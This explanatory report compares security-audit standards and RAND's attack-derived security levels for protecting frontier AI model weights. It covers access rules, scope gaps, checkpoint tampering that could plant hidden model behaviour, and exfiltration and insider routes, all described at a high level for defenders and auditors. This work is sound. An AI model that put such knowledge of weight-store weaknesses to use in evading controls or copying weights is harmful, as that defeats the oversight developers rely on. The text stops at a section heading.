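# Auditing AI developers' security controls against published standards

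## What an AI developer has to guard, and what a security audit does

In a security audit, an examiner compares an organisation's safeguards with a published standard and reports where the two differ. Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, now undergo these audits. They have an unusual asset to protect, the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Competitors, criminals, dishonest employees and foreign intelligence services all have reasons to copy them, and some attackers would rather change the weights than copy them.

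Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, data and know-how. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights can skip the training. The thief must still pay to run the model, which RAND put at the time at below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Running the stolen model elsewhere also escapes the developer's monitoring and any filter that runs on the developer's servers.

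The techniques behind AI progress are also worth stealing, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a separate asset from model weights. According to the paper, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Knowledge of these techniques is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and it can leak in a conversation. Weights, by contrast, are large files stored in a limited number of places, so an auditor has some hope of listing every copy.

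### Where the weights are, and who can reach them

A model's weights first exist in the training cluster, thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) that adjust the weights at every step of training. The training program can read and change them. In practice, so can the researchers who launched it, the cluster's administrators and anyone who can alter the code that runs there. Someone who steals the weights halfway through training gets an unfinished model. Tampering is the more serious risk at this stage, because someone who alters the training data or code can leave a hidden behaviour in the finished model without replacing a file.

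OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives a rare public description of such a cluster. OpenAI built it on Microsoft's Azure cloud, gave each user and program only the permissions its role required, and blocked outgoing network traffic except to listed destinations. The description is now out of date in one respect. Models write and run their own code inside research clusters, so a list of everything that can reach the weights has to include programs that no employee wrote. After a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes (isolated environments) for any work that executes untrusted or model-written code.

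Training programs save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The checkpoint store holds the whole model as ordinary files, which a thief could copy. Training jobs write to the store. Testing jobs, backup software, storage administrators and the programs that send finished models to the serving machines all read from it. In 2024 OpenAI required several people to approve any access to a store of sensitive weights, and made that access expire. If an attacker replaces a checkpoint with an altered one, every later stage passes the altered model on unless the software that loads it first checks the file against a cryptographic fingerprint taken when training ended.

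Researchers' own machines should hold no weights. They hold passwords and session tokens and can be used to request access, so a stolen laptop is dangerous mostly because a thief could use it to impersonate its owner. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on more than 100 new controls, puts the compromise of employee devices first among six routes of attack. The controls against it include a list of the only programs that should run on company devices and a two-person rule for access to the weights. Under that rule, an employee must present a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's consent, and the permission expires after a limited time. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full file, so a developer can put an interface in front of it that answers queries and resists copying.

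By contrast, the serving fleet, the machines that answer users, has to hold the weights in usable form and stay online around the clock. OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* proposes chips that keep weights encrypted until they load, so that an intruder on the host machine or in the storage system finds only ciphertext. The size of the weights also helps the defender here, because limiting outgoing traffic makes them slow to steal. Copying out two terabytes takes about three minutes at ten gigabytes a second, but 23 days at one megabyte a second. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic for this reason, though in 2025 it called its limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough only over time. If someone tampers with the model in the serving fleet, users get an altered model while the checkpoint in storage stays intact, so checking only the stored copy would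 miss the change.

All of these depend on suppliers. Cloud companies and data-centre operators run the buildings and often the lowest layers of software, and a theft at that level may leave no trace in the developer's own logs. Sometimes another organisation owns the whole machine. OpenAI mentions in a letter on public computing that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran its o3 model on the laboratory's supercomputer. Developers manage these risks mainly through contracts and oversight. Anthropic requires partners who host its models to operate equivalent controls, including audit logs, code review by several people and protection against insiders. For data centres abroad, OpenAI promises to continuously oversee everyone with access to its models and systems. The scope of an audit determines whether the auditor can test such promises on the supplier's premises.

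### One rule and the words around it

A control is a safeguard that an organisation says it operates. Controls can be organisational, like a background check before hiring, or technical, like a rule that only named service accounts may read the store of model weights. A service account is an identity that a program, rather than a person, uses to log in.

A control catalogue is a published list of controls that organisations choose from. The best known, NIST SP 800-53, comes from the US standards agency and covers information systems of every sort, so it has general requirements on access but none that mention a weight store. A baseline is a fixed selection from the catalogue for systems of a given importance, so a payroll system gets fewer controls than an air-traffic system. An overlay adds to or changes the baseline for one kind of system or threat. An overlay for AI developers might change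 "limit access to those who need it" to "no human account may read the weight store".

An audit's scope is the set of systems, sites and staff it covers, and the period it covers them for. If the scope includes the main store of model weights but not the backup copy in another region, the auditor can truthfully report that the access rule holds even though forty engineers can read the backup.

Auditors also distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness. Suppose one of the named service accounts belongs to a general-purpose job scheduler that any researcher can direct. The rule is badly designed, because it stops almost nobody even when it is followed all year. Now suppose the list of accounts is well chosen, but in March an engineer added a personal account to fix an urgent fault and nobody removed it until September. The design was sound, but the control failed to operate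 for six months. Such exceptions are common in research. OpenAI said that allowing them, with other controls to compensate, is vital in some cases, and Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work.

### The steps of an audit

The parties first choose a standard, because without one the auditor can only give opinions. Choosing one is harder for weights than for customer data. In 2024 OpenAI described protecting weights as a bespoke problem, for which it was considering existing standards plus custom controls. The parties then agree on the scope. In the running example, the audit could cover January to June and every store that holds weights of released and unreleased models, including copies at the cloud supplier.

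The auditor then needs evidence. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts what an auditor might see into structural, procedural, operational and technical information. For the weight store, these would be, in order, the access policy, the document that describes how the permission system works, an interview with the engineer who runs it, and the live permission list with six months of read logs. Only the technical information shows directly who read the weights. It is also the most sensitive, and every auditor who receives it is another person an attacker could target.

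The auditor compares the evidence with the rule and records findings. A useful finding is specific, for example that on 14 March an administrator gave a personal account read access, the account was used to read two checkpoints, and no one reviewed the grant until September. The report lists each finding, usually with a severity grade and the company's reply. In this example, the company removes the account and, ideally, makes future grants expire automatically. The auditor then retests to check that the account is gone and that a new temporary grant expires. Without a retest, readers of the report have to rely on the company's claim that it fixed the problem.

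### Who does the auditing

In a self-assessment, the people who run the security controls also assess them. This is cheap, and they know where the exceptions are, but nobody independent checks the controls.

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, which puts some distance between them and the teams they review. Gomez and colleagues describe an in-house team, a team led by an employee who brings in outside specialists, and a fully outsourced service. They favour the second because it lets the company keep its most sensitive material among employees. The auditor's independence is still open to doubt, however, because the company pays the auditor's salary.

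In a customer audit, a buyer checks the security of what it is relying on. A bank that plans to build on a developer's model may send a questionnaire or negotiate a right to inspect. Few customers have the leverage or expertise to inspect a training cluster, and their first concern is their own data, so a customer audit may never examine the systems that store the model's weights.

In an independent audit, an outside firm or public body with no stake in the result does the work and gives an opinion that others can rely on. The familiar results are SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, both of which Anthropic listed in 2025. According to Gomez and colleagues, outside assurance of AI developers has so far consisted largely of such certificates and tests of particular model capabilities, with little evidence that it covers governance or organisational controls as a whole. *Frontier AI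 Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of both safety and security practices at the leading companies. Even outside audits vary in independence, because the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### Present, working, sufficient

A security audit can address several questions that need different evidence, and people who read "the company passed its audit" tend to confuse them. One is whether a control is present. For the weight store, an auditor can check this in an afternoon by opening the permission settings and finding a list of service accounts. Another is whether the control works. Checking that requires logs over the whole audit period, a search for exceptions, and preferably an attempt to read the store from an account that is not on the list.

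An auditor cannot tell whether the whole set of controls stops a given attacker by examining the weight store alone. An intruder who takes over the program that sends models to the serving fleet can read the checkpoints through a permitted account, and so steal the weights even though the access rule is in place and working. To rule this out, the auditor has to name an attacker, work out the routes open to that attacker and check whether something blocks each of them. RAND defined five attacker classes with matching security levels so that claims about which attackers the controls stop can be precise.

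Anthropic's 2025 standard shows how much the choice of attacker matters. The company aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and counted hacktivists, criminal groups and corporate spies among those attackers. It excluded both state programmes that target Anthropic specifically and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These insiders are the people best placed to copy the weights. The two-person rule still applies to them, but even if an auditor found every control in perfect order, the standard would give no basis for saying that such an insider would fail.

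Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also discuss the gap between having controls and being secure in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda by the security company Irregular, RAND and others. They warn that without protocols that test real security outcomes, compliance may become box-checking, with companies improving their scores but barely improving their defences. They call for research into whether different assessors reach the same result and whether companies that score well have fewer incidents.

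Their agenda ranks audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance, but that rank is sensitive to individual ratings. Fourteen people at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, rated candidate projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 and averaged them, so a single 5 counted as much as ten 4s. Audit protocols averaged 36.83, which put them eighth, and they moved up to seventh when the researchers merged two higher-ranked items on information sharing. The published average and spread are consistent with twelve raters, four of whom gave a 5. If so, had one of those four given a 4 instead, the average would have fallen to about 29 and the item would have dropped out of the top ten.

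Irregular also sells security audits to AI developers, and its staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses both facts and reports that outside reviewers received the disclosure before they judged the work. The ranking is fair evidence that a small group of specialists thinks the protocols are missing, but weak evidence of how urgent they are compared with, for example, tamper-proof hardware for weights, which ranked one place lower.

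Evidence about a developer's controls comes from analysis of likely attacks, auditors' examinations, inspectors with inside access, automated checks, penetration tests, red teams (people or systems used to attack as a real adversary would), and the record of past breaches. Each source is more informative about some of these questions than others, and anyone turning the findings into a score has to decide how much weight to give each source.

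## General security catalogues and their versions for AI

Security auditors of technology companies mostly work from three general standards: NIST SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 criteria. Hospitals, banks and software companies also use them. Several organisations have published or started versions for AI. NIST has not yet published a draft of its controls for AI developers, the version that would matter most to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic.

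### How the three general standards work

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), better known as SP 800-53, is 492 pages long and groups controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. The code for access control is AC, and AC-6 covers least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the access its tasks need. Many controls have enhancements, numbered in brackets, that make them stronger or more specific. For example, AC-6(7) adds a regular review of who holds which privileges.

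Many controls also contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. AC-6(7), for example, amounts to "review the privileges of [these roles] every [so often]". An auditor has nothing definite to test until the organisation fills in the blanks.

The current edition also leaves open who or what carries out a control. Schellman, an audit firm, gives the rule on identifying users as an example. In the previous edition the rule began with "The information system", while the current one states only the result to achieve. A developer can therefore enforce a rule on the weight store in software, or rely on an administrator to follow a written procedure, which is much easier to skip.

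Organisations rarely need the whole catalogue. A companion document, SP 800-53B, lists the controls in three baselines: low, moderate and high. An organisation chooses a baseline by estimating how much harm would result if the system's data leaked, changed or became unavailable. Limited harm leads to the low baseline, serious harm to the moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm to the high. The organisation then adds and removes controls to suit its circumstances.

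Least privilege first appears in the moderate baseline. AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve actions the organization selects, is not in the low, moderate or high baseline, so a developer could implement the entire high baseline and still let one employee copy the weights alone. NIST added several controls to the catalogue in August 2025, but according to its *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*, it left the baselines unchanged.

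SP 800-53 is voluntary for private companies unless they sell to the US government. Contractors must implement it under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. An AI developer's FedRAMP approval covers the service that an agency buys, but it may not cover the cluster that trained the model.

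ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the routines by which a company finds its security risks, chooses controls, checks them and fixes problems. The 2022 edition has an annex of 93 reference controls. Based on its risk assessment, the company writes a statement of applicability that lists the controls it needs, the reason for each and whether it has implemented them. The company must also explain there why it left out any of the annex controls.

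An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that a certification body found that a company's information security management system met the standard within the scope the company set. The certificate normally cites the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company chose, without reproducing it, so outsiders may not know what those controls are.

SOC 2 comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Its trust services criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. The criteria describe results, and the company writes its own controls to achieve them. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion as suggestions. The company also describes the system being audited, and the auditor's opinion applies only to that system.

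### The weight store under each standard

The table shows what each standard requires for access to a store of model weights.

| Standard | Requirement | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53: AC-6 and AC-6(7) | Give accounts only the access their tasks need, and review privileges regularly | Which tasks need the weights, whose privileges to review, and how often |
| ISO/IEC 27001: annex controls 5.15, 8.2 and 8.3 | Set access rules that fit business and security needs, restrict privileged access, and follow the company's own access policy | The content of the policy, and whether the store is in scope |
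| SOC 2: criteria CC6.1 and CC6.3 | Protect information assets, and grant and remove access by role, with least privilege and separation of duties in mind | The objectives, the roles, the controls and the boundary of the system |

These choices can matter more than the requirement. For example, the engineer's personal account stayed on the weight store's access list from March to September. If the developer had filled in AC-6(7) as "every seven days, for every account that can read the weights", a reviewer should have found the account within a week. If it had written "every year, for administrators", the account could have stayed that long without anyone missing a review. Both versions satisfy the text of AC-6(7), although an auditor might object that a yearly review is too rare for a store this sensitive.

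Under ISO/IEC 27001, the finding would depend largely on the access policy. If the policy let engineers take emergency access with no end date, the auditor would find it hard to record the March account as a breach of the company's own rules, and would have to argue that the policy itself doesn't fit the risk. Under SOC 2, if the company had promised quarterly reviews, reviewers should have found the account at the end of March. If they missed it or skipped the review, the auditor would have a specific failure to report.

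None of the three standards limits how many people may read the weights. If a developer gives 400 researchers read access because it believes their work requires it, an auditor can ask for reasons but has no limit to check that number against. Control sets designed around attacks on weights, such as RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 Standard, leave fewer of these decisions to the developer.

General standards let each organization set many of the details because a single number would not suit both a hospital and a bank. A reader who knows only which standard a developer follows therefore learns very little about the security of its weight store. To judge that security, the reader needs the filled-in parameters from SP 800-53, the access policy and scope from ISO/IEC 27001, or the system description and controls from the SOC 2 report.

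### Standards written for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue that assigns duties to different parties, including the companies that train models. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists checks for auditors to make on each control. For the control on independent assessments, auditors should confirm that those assessments cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A developer whose SOC 2 report covers only its customer-facing service would fail that check.

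The 13 controls in the matrix's model security group cover subjects such as training pipeline security, scanning model files for malicious content, cryptographic signatures and safe file formats. They are more useful against tampering than theft, since none specifies who may read the weights. Access rules are in other parts of the matrix. Under the guidelines there, auditors should check that logs record access to model weights and that monitoring can detect someone copying a model out.

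Some of the minimum requirements are low, even those against tampering. Control MDS-08 requires developers to compare checkpoints with their cryptographic fingerprints at least once a year, according to risk, and whenever a checkpoint changes hands. An attacker who altered a checkpoint the day after the yearly comparison could go unnoticed for almost twelve months. MDS-09 closes much of this gap by requiring developers to verify a model's signature every time a program loads the model from storage. This check will detect the change if the developer signed the file before the attacker altered it. Signing doesn't protect against an attacker who altered the model during training, because the developer would then sign the altered version.

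Two problems make the guidelines awkward for auditing infrastructure. Many of the checks concern how the model behaves, such as bias, hallucination and drift, so a company could do well on the matrix overall even if it protects its stored model weights poorly. The text is also unfinished in places. The guidelines for model providers on safe file formats, for instance, instead describe the duties of the company that runs the service around the model.

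NIST's SP 800-218A, from 2024, addresses model weights more directly. It extends a general list of secure software practices to companies that build generative AI and other powerful models, and its added tasks include protecting model weights from unauthorised access and modification. The recommended measures include least privilege, continuous monitoring and, in proportion to the risk, encryption and approval by several people. Because it is guidance on practices, a company can follow it without committing to particular settings. It also covers only development, so deployment and operation, including the serving fleet, are out of scope.

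ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a system for managing AI responsibly. It is easily mistaken for a security standard because it is structured like ISO/IEC 27001, which describes a system for protecting information. Its annex has 38 controls on subjects such as AI policy, impact assessments, data quality, information for users and relations with suppliers. None of them requires a company to restrict who can read the model weights, encrypt the weights or limit outgoing traffic. A company can include theft among the risks it manages under the standard, and many companies use it alongside ISO/IEC 27001. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by itself is very weak evidence that the weights are hard to steal.

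### NIST's overlay project

NIST announced its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project in August 2025. Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, reported that the agency was worried about generative models, predictive analytics and autonomous agents. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents from before the change keep the old name.

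According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can set parameter values, change controls and add guidance. An overlay for developers could therefore fill in the blank in AC-6(7) with "every seven days". Adoption would be voluntary, but every company that adopted the overlay would work to the same interval.

In an annotated outline for a January workshop, NIST (2026) planned five volumes under the number IR 8605. The first explains the method. The others cover, in order, predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers (IR 8605C) and AI agents. Predictive AI means systems that forecast or classify, such as software that ranks job applicants.

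The project is late. NIST said in an early set of questions and answers that it aimed to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January 2026 outline moved the target for the first two volumes to the third quarter of that fiscal year (April to June 2026). The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no public draft of any volume when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026, only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. NIST planned to complete the series in 2027 if it had the resources, but the delay makes that date doubtful for the developers' volume.

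The January outline covers predictive AI, but it shows how NIST adapts controls for AI. NIST added new discussion to all 11 sample controls, which is explanatory text that organisations can use as they see fit. It did not change the requirement in any of them, and it filled in a parameter in only one, the control on vulnerability scanning. Under that control, the organisation should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so it still has to choose the regular interval.

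In its new discussion of AC-6, NIST suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents their own separate identities, and limiting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. This would correct the badly designed rule in the earlier example, which let in a general-purpose job scheduler. But organisations need only "consider" separate identities, so an auditor could not record a shared account as a failure based on that sentence alone.

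The sample on preventing exfiltration, SC-7(10), fits a frontier developer less well. NIST assumed that a leak may have less impact during development and training, so it applied the control only to deployment and maintenance. Much of the discussion concerns attackers who extract information by using the model rather than by copying its files. This approach is reasonable for a company that runs a maintenance-prediction tool, but using it in the developers' volume would leave out the checkpoints of unreleased models, which are among the most valuable targets.

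NIST called the sample incomplete and invited comments on all of it. It named dozens of further candidates in a longer list, including penetration testing and automatic voltage controls but not two-person approval.

### Overlays for the machines that train models

NIST has already finished a different overlay, SP 800-234, which it published in May 2026 (NIST, 2026). It covers high-performance computing, which means large clusters of machines that work together on one problem, and its covered uses include training AI models. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline and adapts 60 controls to such clusters. It is the nearest fit for an auditor who needs a published version of SP 800-53 for a training cluster today, although NIST designed it for high-performance computing in general, including scientific simulation.

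*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, examines how AI data centres differ from scientific computing systems. For example, the access zone has a much larger role in an AI data centre, and storage often exchanges data with outside systems. The draft divides a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and identifies the threats to it. It excludes the building, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel, which NIST leaves to a related project. The draft is groundwork for later guidelines and offers basic recommendations, but it does not yet provide a set of controls that an auditor could hold a developer to.

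The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains why general standards fit AI training clusters poorly. The think tank surveyed widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, and applied them to a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It found many of the controls still valid, but the standards make assumptions about networks that don't hold in such a data centre. An ordinary company can inspect traffic where its network meets the internet. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips at extremely high volume, over links that have no point where a security device could inspect it.

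The foundation also identifies gaps around checkpoints and the management plane. It found that existing standards don't sufficiently cover who can access checkpoints and whether anyone has altered them, and it recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. The management plane is the set of systems that administrators use to control the machines, including a small controller on each server that works independently of the server's main software. An attacker who takes over this plane can spread across the cluster. The foundation recommends giving the management network the strictest protection.

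SP 800-234 and the COSAiS outline both start from NIST's moderate baseline, while the foundation recommends the high one. The high baseline fits NIST's definitions better, at least for the largest developers, because the theft of a frontier model by a hostile state looks closer to severe harm than to serious harm. NIST has invited comments on the moderate assumption and intends to revisit it. However, moving to the high baseline would not bring in two-person approval for the weight store, so NIST would have to add that to the overlay separately.

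### Why a mapping does not prove equivalence

Mappings, also called crosswalks, link the controls in one catalogue to related controls in another, which helps a company that has passed one audit reuse the result for the next. NIST publishes a mapping between SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, and commercial compliance software contains many more. A typical entry links AC-6 in SP 800-53 to the ISO control on privileged access.

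When a mapping links two controls, the link means only that they have something in common. Satisfying control *A* guarantees satisfying control *B* only if every arrangement that satisfies *A* also satisfies *B*. The controls are equivalent only if the reverse is true as well. If only some of the arrangements that satisfy *A* also satisfy *B*, a company can satisfy *A* with an arrangement that fails *B*. NIST's 2024 guidance on mappings, IR 8477, distinguishes these cases, but many published mappings give only the link.

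A mapping based only on the text of two controls cannot show whether a company that passes one also passes the other, because the answer depends on the values the company chose. For example, a mapping will link the ISO requirement to review access rights according to company policy with NIST's AC-6(7), which requires privilege reviews at a frequency the company fills in. If the company reviews access yearly, as its policy requires, but has filled in "every seven days" for AC-6(7), it passes the ISO requirement and fails AC-6(7). If it has filled in "every year" for the same accounts, it passes both, although the mapping has not changed.

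Chains of mappings are even less reliable than single mappings. AC-6, the least-privilege control, overlaps with the ISO controls on access, which overlap with SOC 2 criterion CC6.1, which also covers encryption. Software that follows these links could list proof of the weight store's encryption as evidence for least privilege. Even with excellent encryption, least privilege has failed if 400 researchers have accounts that decrypt the files automatically.

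Companies can still save work by sharing evidence across standards. For example, a single export of the weight store's permission list is relevant to all three, but the auditor has to judge it separately against each requirement.

The planned overlay for AI developers will face the same difficulty. NIST describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and to draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. If the overlay only links controls to practices, such as least privilege to "protect model weights", it will be a helpful index, but NIST would also have to fill in parameters or add requirements to make two developers' results comparable.

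### Which certificates developers publish, and for what

Developers' public claims mostly concern the products they sell. In 2025, OpenAI's security pages advertised a SOC 2 report for its business versions of ChatGPT and for its API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic listed SOC 2 reports and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that year, and had announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January. The relevant certificates for Google DeepMind's models belong largely to Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini. xAI advertised a SOC 2 report to business customers of its API. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so businesses could run them on a cloud company's machines and rely on that company's certificates.

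A list of certified products does not show whether the audit covered the training cluster. It probably covered at least some of the servers that run models for customers, because customer data passes through them. Customer data need not enter the cluster that trains the next model, so a company could exclude that cluster and still give customers the assurance they wanted. The audit might then cover the copy of the weights on the customer-facing servers but omit the checkpoint store and every unreleased model.

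The scope statement on an ISO certificate and the system description in a SOC 2 report show which systems the audit covered. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement. Anyone who obtains one can check whether the description includes the training cluster, the checkpoint store, its backups and the cloud supplier's part of the system. If it covers only "the API and supporting infrastructure", the reader should ask the company whether that includes the checkpoint store.

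## Control sets derived from attacks on weights and AI clusters

General catalogues list safeguards and leave each developer to match them to its own risks. Some security researchers instead list the ways someone could steal a model's weights, estimate which attackers could manage each one, and choose controls to stop them. An auditor using such a control set can ask which attack each control should stop and see which attacks have no control against them.

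RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) contains the best-known control set for AI developers that was derived from attacks. According to FedRAMP's *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology*, a US government team did related work for cloud services between July 2019 and June 2020. The team scored existing controls from SP 800-53 by how well they protect against, detect and respond to current threats. Because RAND started with the attacks, it could add measures that SP 800-53 lacks, such as putting a secret prefix before every user's prompt.

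### How RAND listed the attacks

RAND's researchers collected possible attacks from published sources and from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They listed an attack if they found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in cases that remain secret. Outsiders can't check the secret cases, which concern a small number of advanced attacks by states.

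The list has 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Many are familiar, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password or exploiting outdated software. Five are specific to AI, including model distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy on the original model's answers. Fifteen involve physical access, suppliers or people, ranging from a malicious USB device to bribery and a military takeover of the site.

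RAND limited its list of 38 attack vectors to theft. It left out poisoned training data, for example, so a developer could block all 38 vectors and still train a model with a hidden behaviour. The list also depends on the asset being protected. RAND researchers listed 44 vectors when they applied the same method to the techniques behind AI progress.

### Who could carry out each attack

RAND defined five classes of attacker by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers looking for easy targets. OC3 covers crime syndicates, corporate spies and insiders, including a senior researcher with access to sensitive systems. An OC4 operation is comparable to 100 skilled people working for a year with up to $10 million, backed by a state's infrastructure and legal protection. An OC5 operation is comparable to 1,000 people working for several years with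 up to $1 billion.

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can appear in two of them. According to RAND, the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities.

The researchers then asked the experts how likely a single operation from each class would be to succeed with each attack, and turned the answers into scores from 1 to 5. Each point covers 20 percentage points, so 1 means a chance of up to 20% and 5 means more than 80%. Two of the 38 rows show how much the attacks differ:

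| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

According to the table, a crime syndicate has a 60–80% chance of success with a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker has not yet found or fixed. The chance is at most 20% with a side-channel attack, in which the attacker works out secrets from physical traces such as a machine's radio emissions.

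RAND counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards stealing the weights, even if several more steps remained, so these estimates are not the chances of a completed theft. Suppose a thief needs to break in, gain wider permissions and copy the files out, with a 70% chance of success at each step. If the steps are independent, the thief completes all three about 34% of the time. A real thief can retry a failed step or switch to another route, which makes the chance higher.

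The scores also assume that the target is an average technology company with only basic protection, except where the attack is aimed at a particular defence. A developer with strong security should do better than these scores, but the table gives no way to calculate by how much.

All the scores are based on expert judgement. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the researchers combined their numbers, ranges and written remarks into what they called a "center of mass" of opinion. They overruled an expert's claim only where known cases contradicted it. Opinions varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on side channels, so the second row of the table is much less certain than the first.

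RAND also gave reasons the scores may be too low. National security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on an attack's full cost can also be misleading, because a state that has already built its tools can reuse them for very little.

### From scores to five security levels

Each security level is the protection needed against the attacker class with the same number. RAND assigned each measure to the level of the weakest attacker class that scores above 1 on the attack the measure prevents. Protection against individual zero-days therefore starts at SL2, and protection against side channels starts at SL4.

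The published benchmarks fit the rule well for side channels. At SL4, the developer protects the weight store against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks that use leaked emissions. At SL5, the developer adds advanced measures, such as deliberate noise and time delays. The benchmarks fit less closely for zero-days. RAND's main defence against them is several independent layers of security, which it requires from SL3. The researchers said they used the scores as one input and set the levels through rounds of discussion with experts.

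Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, a log of access to sensitive assets |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, a restricted interface to the weights, two independent security layers |
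| SL4 | Standard state operations | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | Weights on a completely isolated network outside production use, eight independent layers |

The vector that RAND calls "additional (less secure) copies" shows how an auditor can use the levels. It scores 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5 across the five attacker classes, so even amateurs have some chance of success. A backup that forty engineers can read is one such copy. Under the benchmarks, the developer keeps sensitive data inside the organisation at SL1, monitors copies of the weights across its network at SL2, and moves the weights into a central, restricted store at SL3. An auditor checking SL3 should search the network for copies as well as test the central store, because securing that store won't stop a thief who finds a backup elsewhere.

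RAND's rule treats an attack with a score of 1 as out of reach for that class of attacker, but a score of 1 can mean a chance of success as high as 20%. If ten independent attackers each had a 20% chance, at least one would succeed about 89% of the time. At 5% each, the figure would be about 40%. RAND warned that the combined chance rises with the number of attempts. A developer that many groups want to steal from may therefore need some measures from the level above.

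The definition of SL5 is also more cautious than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" most or all of its attackers, while one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND said SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

### How far the experts agreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An auditor who confirms that a developer has every SL4 measure has shown that the developer follows one synthesis of these views, but whether those measures would stop a state is still in dispute.

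Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on numbers as low as the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The 400 researchers with read access in the earlier example would far exceed the strict limit. Experts were just as divided over limits on how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some called these limits extremely useful, and others called them ineffective and harmful to normal work.

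The experts also agreed more about which measures to include than about which matter most. This is a problem for anyone turning the benchmarks into a score, because a score has to give each measure a weight, even if the weights are all equal.

RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and said they should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. A developer can reach the same level of protection in a slightly different way, so an auditor would be wrong to fail a developer for one missing measure without asking what it does instead. However, a developer that consistently falls short of a level's benchmarks probably lacks that level of protection.

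### RAND's 262 controls for Security Level 3

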